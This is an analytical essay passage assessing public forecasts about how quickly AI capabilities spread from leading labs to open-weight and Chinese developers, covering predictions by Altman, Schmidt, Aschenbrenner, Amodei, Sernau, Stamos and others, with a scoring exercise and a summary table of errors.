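If a follower had instead appeared after exactly three months, applying the same rule to the chance of a match at that moment would have raised the probability to 68%. With a single fixed rate, six months without a match would not change the chance of one in the next six, because exp(−ht) is memoryless.

Months without news can also mean that a follower is more likely to appear soon. Lags between AI developers tend to fall between two and 14 months, so a follower that hasn't appeared by month five may be about to. A forecaster who lowers the probability every month without news will reach the lowest figure just before the follower is most likely to arrive. Direct signs that a follower is close, such as a new model on sale from a company that usually publishes its models, are better evidence than the lack of news.

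## How forecasts about the spread of AI capabilities have fared

The forecast for GPT-6 Astra won't resolve until 2027, but people have been making public predictions about the spread of AI since at least 2023, and we can already check several of them against events. Most were made in interviews, essays or blog posts, without a threshold or probability. To judge them fairly, we have to go back to what each person first said, because the version people quote later is often bolder.

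### Forecasts that the leaders would stay ahead

In June 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took questions in India. Zee News reports that a former Google vice president asked him where an Indian team should start if it wanted to build a substantial foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other products run on. Altman answered, "It's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models." According to DailyAI, he added that it was his listeners' job to try anyway.

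Some people took this to mean that nobody could catch OpenAI. DeepSeek-R1 provided a counterexample 19 months later by matching o1. Storyboard18 describes the remark more narrowly, as a claim about small teams with limited budgets, which has held up much better. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 cost only $5.6 million, but DeepSeek was not a small team. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, cites reports that the company had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which he values at about $1 billion. Altman said on his return to India in February 2025 that people may have taken his remark out of context, and that he still thought it expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-trained models.

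Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told Bloomberg that the United States was "two or three years probably" ahead of China in AI and that he expected the lead to last "for a while", according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*. Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI* had reported the claim by May 2024. At about that time DeepSeek released V2, which matched GPT-4 by Epoch AI's rule for ties, 14 months after GPT-4's release. That is the longest lag Epoch AI has found between Chinese and American models since 2023, so the lead was probably about half as long as Schmidt thought, or less.

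Schmidt later withdrew the estimate. In CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he says "I'm now wrong" and names Alibaba's Qwen among the Chinese models that had caught up or come very close. Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems* reports that he also said China had caught up over six months "in a way that is remarkable". China did gain ground in this period, but part of the sudden change was Schmidt correcting an estimate that had been too high from the start. A forecast of how long a lead will last starts from an estimate of its current size, so his forecast would have been too long even if he had predicted all later developments correctly.

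Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that there would be "far more divergence" between laboratories, between countries, and between closed and open models, because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their methods. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his essay on the future of AI, he wrote that a few American laboratories would be "way ahead" unless their secrets leaked. He thought that having the secrets could be equivalent to having 10 or 100 times as much computing power.

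We can check his forecast using his own figures. He assumed that algorithms become about 3.2 times as efficient each year, which is half an order of magnitude. At that rate, a tenfold advantage lasts two years and a hundredfold advantage lasts four. Two years after he wrote, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about four months behind, or six if a tie doesn't count as catching up. At his rate, a six-month lead is an advantage of about 1.8-fold (10^0.25).

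This forecast is hard to count as a plain failure because of its condition about leaks. Aschenbrenner also predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and he thought such leaks were China's most likely way to stay competitive. Together, the two statements imply that he expected China to keep up unless security improved a great deal, and China did keep up. But nobody has shown that leaks were the reason. DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model two months after OpenAI did and later published its method, and several Chinese companies trained on American models' outputs. Leaks to China also can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic stayed so close to each other. His forecast was therefore wrong about the effect of secrecy if the secrets held, but nobody can score it if they leaked.

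In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviewed the essay's other dated predictions and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had expected governments to treat AI as a security matter, but looser export controls and commercial deals did not fit that prediction. Forecasts of how a capability will spread depend on both kinds of prediction, because even if a trend in training costs continues for years, one official can change the rules in a day.

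Some scenarios implicitly forecast that AI capabilities will stay with a few developers, without arguing for it. *AI 2027*, a widely read story of how AI might develop, uses the term "open source" only once, according to *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI*. If a story includes only a few companies, the capabilities stay with them by default, and readers may absorb that assumption without noticing.

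### Amodei's argument about reasoning models

Amodei wrote his essay in January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1. He accepted that R1 had essentially replicated o1 and said this was possible because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new. Every company was still spending little on it, and going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, so for the time being any company with a strong base model could build a good reasoning model. He predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as the leading companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

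The argument is reasonable and follows from the formula for training costs, in which a follower's disadvantage grows as the leaders spend more. But almost two years later, more companies had good reasoning models. In an interview with ChinaTalk shortly after R1's release, Amodei counted three to five American companies at or near the frontier and one in China. By the end of 2026, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek had all published strong reasoning models, and Moonshot's was 64 days behind the closed frontier when the company released its weights.

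Amodei could reply that "good" should mean matching the leader on the hardest tasks. GPT-6 Astra's lead in hacking is an example of the separation he expected. But general ability kept spreading after he forecast it would stop. Followers may have kept up by increasing their budgets, finding more efficient methods, using distillation or obtaining restricted chips, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

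He was much better at measuring the lag than at predicting how it would change. He judged DeepSeek-V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older, which is well within the range that Epoch AI later found.

The essay's larger prediction is not yet due. Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He predicted that if China could get millions of chips by then, both it and the United States would have such AI. If not, only the United States and its allies would, at least temporarily. An early reply to the LessWrong copy of the essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, called this second prediction wrong. To know which prediction applies, a judge would first have to establish how many chips China had. That is difficult because smugglers' sales aren't public.

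Many people who reasoned from computing power expected the gap to widen. Nathan Lambert, the researcher who tried to estimate the effect of distillation, wrote in mid-2026 that he was surprised closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers had. 4o4-ai, which summarises his predictions, reports that he now thinks closed laboratories have a different advantage, because products such as Claude Code give them feedback from real users that they can keep training their models on, and that developers of open-weight models can't easily get. He also expects Chinese developers of open models to run short of money "as soon as later this year", and their models to show the effects three to nine months later. "As soon as" gives an earliest date but no latest one, so the forecast wouldn't be proved wrong if 2026 ended without a shortage.

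### Forecasts that the lead would disappear

The best-known forecast that AI capabilities would spread quickly began as an internal document at Google. Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, circulated it in early April 2023 (Fortune, 2023), and SemiAnalysis published it a month later as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). Sernau argued that neither company had a lasting advantage, that open models were closing the gap "astonishingly quickly", and that they would eventually eclipse OpenAI's models unless OpenAI changed its stance.

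He had watched hobbyists and students work on Meta's LLaMA for about a month after its weights leaked. One had run a version on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. A group of universities trained Vicuna for $300, and it seemed about as good as Google's own chatbot. Berkeley's Koala cost $100 to train, and in more than half of comparisons people either preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference.

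These tests measured which answers people liked in short conversations, and Sernau himself called Vicuna's evaluation method suspect. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only weeks before he wrote, and open models took about 14 months to catch up with it. By December 2026 they had not overtaken, let alone eclipsed, the best closed models on general ability.

The document was also wrong about how open models would improve. Sernau thought that very large models were slowing Google down and that people would get further by improving small ones quickly and cheaply. Instead, well-funded companies closed most of the gap by building very large models of their own. Kimi K3, which led the open models in the summer of 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, over 200 times as many as Vicuna. Sernau's prediction that people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was comparable also did poorly, at least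 at first. Closed providers took 96% of spending on OpenRouter in mid-2025.

He was right that no company would keep a particular capability for long. One of his reasons, which still matters, was that researchers were leaving Google regularly, so he assumed that competitors knew whatever Google knew. But he wrongly concluded that the leader would lose because each advantage was temporary. A leader can keep finding new advantages as the old ones spread.

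The second forecast of this kind, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), gives an exact date. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, made it in mid-2026 by drawing a line through the lag between open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero about six months after the forecast was made.

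Dborin was joking. In the same post, he repeated the calculation on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed at just under five months. Much of the fall on the main index came from coding, where open models had gone from 15 months behind to a month or two. On most of the other tests, the lag had grown moderately.

On 3 December, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. He used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is a different scale from Dborin's, but Dborin's index doesn't support a lag of zero either, since at least two closed Claude models had scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If we accept Raschka's figure, the line's prediction of zero lag was wrong by 93 days, and the flat average of roughly 150 days was wrong by about 57. The title's prediction that an open model would appear that week was correct, but the model, Amazon Ergo, was 175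 days behind.

A straight line is a poor model for a lag approaching zero, because followers lose their advantages as they catch up. A developer six months behind knows what is possible, can hire people who have done it and can train on a better model's answers, but once it catches up, it has to make the next discovery itself. We should therefore expect the lag to level off above zero unless a follower becomes a leader. The same objection applies to extending Mozilla's growth rates to the summer of 2027.

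Srinivas Mukkamala, who runs the security company Securin, made a claim nearly as strong as Dborin's. In July 2026 he told SC Media, "What's frontier this month is open-weight in a few weeks." By Raschka's measurements, Kimi K3 was almost 14 weeks behind when it was released that month, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was nine weeks behind in November. "A few months" would have been accurate, and that lag is still short enough to justify his advice to test hospitals and power grids the way an attacker would.

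### How soon others would match Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said only that "it will not be long" before such capabilities spread. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes this and a more useful forecast by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. He said defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up in finding bugs. After that, he thought, every ransomware gang would be able to find and exploit bugs.

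On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it expected "many other AI companies" to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. That period runs from 2 December 2026 to 2 June 2027, so it had only just begun when Raschka measured the lag.

Closed rivals caught up faster than a casual reader of that forecast would expect. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, before Anthropic published its estimate. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. By July, SC Media reported that GPT-5.6 had passed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

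Anthropic's forecast was about "many" companies, so OpenAI's speed alone doesn't make it wrong. How many companies had followed by December depends on what we accept as proof, because no one has specified a test for "Mythos-class". OpenAI clearly had followed, and Moonshot had by its own test results. DeepSeek may have too, because its V4.1 Flash scored higher than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on an exploit test that Moonshot ran. A lenient judge could have reached a higher count in July. By then the Chinese firm 360 Security Technology had announced what its founder called "China's version of Mythos", and the Japanese company Sakana AI was claiming to match Mythos Preview on engineering and science tests with a system that passes work among several models.

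The evidence on open-weight models changed considerably between July and November. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), dated 23 July, reports tests by the British and American institutes that included ExploitBench. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Three and a half months after the Mythos announcement, the open model with the strongest general ability was far behind the leaders in hacking, and Stamos's forecast looked as if it had underestimated how much time defenders would have.

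Z.ai released GLM-5.3 a few weeks later. In Z.ai's own tests, it slightly beat Mythos 5 at finding flaws, less than five months after Stamos spoke. Open models took longer to catch up at writing exploits. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench, and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed that score in Moonshot's results when its weights came out on 4 November, almost seven months after he spoke. Six months is a good estimate for both skills, provided the developers' own scores are roughly right and the target is Mythos Preview as it was in April. If Stamos meant that open models would match the best closed models of October, he was wrong, because Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra were well ahead at writing exploits by then. His warning about ransomware gangs is a separate claim about what criminals would do, which benchmarks don't measure.

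The biggest surprise came from Anthropic. In a June statement, it said that general release of Mythos-level capabilities would require strong safeguards that, as far as it knew, no AI developer had yet built. One week later it released Fable 5 for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and Mythos have the same underlying model, and that Anthropic was deliberately cautious at launch, so even some legitimate security work would go to the older Opus 4.8. Anyone forecasting when the public could use a Mythos-class model would have needed to watch Anthropic more closely than its rivals. The public waited 63 days for one, although the hacking functions stayed restricted.

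The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* also reported Moonshot's promise of a release date for the K3.1 Pro weights. That promise was a better guide to what the company would do, because Moonshot had a finished model and controlled its release, whereas Anthropic in June was describing a problem it was still working on. A dated promise from a company that can keep it deserves much more weight than a statement about how hard something will be.

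### What it would take to score them

None of these forecasters gave a probability for the claim, so we can't calculate a Brier score without inventing probabilities for them. It is still worth doing this once to see how much the missing details matter.

Suppose that by "6 to 12 months" Anthropic meant an 80% chance that the event would fall in that period and a 10% chance that it would come sooner. Suppose also that the event is an open-weight model matching or beating Mythos Preview's 57.2% on ExploitBench. According to Moonshot's results, this happened in November, before the period began, so the forecast's score on the question "Will it happen before 2 December?" is (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, which is very bad. If CAISI tested the same model and it fell short, the score would be 0.1², or 0.01, which is excellent. If the chance of early arrival were 20%, the two scores would be 0.64 and 0.04.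 The test is also unfair to Anthropic, because its forecast was about "many other AI companies", and a single open model is a much easier condition to meet.

A version that someone could score fairly might be "By 2 June 2027, will at least three developers other than Anthropic have models that score 57.2% or more on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests?" Anthropic could have given this a probability of 80% and still said everything it wanted to say.

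Dborin's post shows the same problem within a single text. A reader who trusted its title and gave a 90% chance of a zero lag on 3 December would score 0.81, while one who trusted the 18 benchmarks further down and gave a 5% chance would score 0.0025.

Other forecasts are too vague even for this exercise. Sernau's "eventually" and Schmidt's "for a while" set no deadline. Schmidt also told the US Senate that supporters of closed models argued that greater resources would let those models "surpass open models in capability within the next two to three years". That forecast has a deadline, but closed models already led on general ability, so it is hard to say what would have counted as a failure.

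### Whether the errors form a pattern

| Who | When | Claim | Outcome by early December 2026 | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luke Sernau | April 2023 | The gap is closing very fast, and open models will eventually eclipse OpenAI's | Open models took 14 months to match GPT-4 and still trail | Spread expected too early |
| Sam Altman | June 2023 | It is "hopeless" to compete with OpenAI in training foundation models | DeepSeek, a well-equipped company, matched o1 in January 2025 | Too late if he meant everyone, about right for small teams |
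| Eric Schmidt | By May 2024 | The US is two or three years ahead of China | Measured lags of 4 to 14 months | Too late |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | A few US laboratories will be far ahead unless secrets leak | Open models 4 to 6 months behind in mid-2026 | Too late, or unscorable if secrets leaked |
| Amodei | January 2025 | Soon only a few companies will be able to make good reasoning models | More companies make them | Too late |
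| Alex Stamos | April 2026 | Open models will match the best at finding bugs in about six months | Under five months for finding flaws, seven for exploits | Close |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Many companies will have Mythos-class models in 6 to 12 months | OpenAI has one, and Moonshot by its own results | Not yet due |
| Dborin | Mid-2026 | The lag will reach zero on 3 December (a trend line he doubted) | 93 days on a similar index | Too early |
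| Srinivas Mukkamala | July 2026 | Frontier capabilities become open-weight in a few weeks | Nine to 14 weeks | Too early |

In the table, forecasters expected spread too late four times and too early three times. This count is almost no evidence of which mistake is more common, because anyone who looks for famous predictions of lasting or vanishing leads will find some of each, and they became famous partly because they were wrong. Journalists repeated Altman's remark for years because DeepSeek had made it look foolish. When SemiAnalysis published Sernau's document, it added that it and the other researchers it had asked disagreed with him. They were closer to the truth, but hardly anyone quotes them.

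The errors are not independent either. DeepSeek's rise between the spring of 2024 and January 2025 contradicted Altman's and Schmidt's forecasts and counts heavily against Aschenbrenner's, so three rows of the table largely reflect one surprise. Similarly, most of the nuclear forecasts' scores depended on a handful of countries.

Comparing two statements by the same person is less exposed to selection. Amodei measured DeepSeek's lag well but wrongly predicted that such followers would drop away. Dborin's flat average did better than his trend line. In both cases, assuming the lag would stay the same gave a better forecast than the theory or trend that predicted a change. Schmidt's estimate of the present lag was badly wrong, but it was an impression rather than a measurement.

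This suggests comparing every forecast with a simple rule that requires no knowledge of AI, which is that the next lag will equal the last completed one. The lags that Raschka lists allow a rough test. Using Llama 3.1 405B's lag of 71 days, the rule would have predicted an open model to match the o1 preview 59 days too early. Using R1's 130 days, it would have been 81 days too early for a match to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and using Kimi K3's 95 days, it would have been 31 days too late for a match to Fable 5.1. The rule fails when the pace changes. In May 2024, just after GPT-4's lag had ended, it would have predicted another 14 months, but Llama took only 71 days. Even that forecast would have been much closer than Schmidt's.

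Forecasters' motives are another reason for caution, although they explain less than they seem to. Altman was speaking to potential competitors. Amodei wanted stricter chip controls, which are easier to defend if they can preserve a lead. His company's June forecast of rapid spread supported its call for urgent repairs. The two claims are compatible, since a leader can stay ahead while each of its older capabilities spreads, though they may look like a prediction changed to suit the argument. An interested party's forecast is best checked against its reasons and its record, because we can't tell from the interest alone how far off it is.

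To find out which error is more common, someone would have to choose a set of sources in advance, record every forecast in them on the day it appears, and score them all, including the dull ones. Tetlock's team could measure bias in nuclear forecasts because it had collected the forecasts, with probabilities, up to 25 years before it knew the results.
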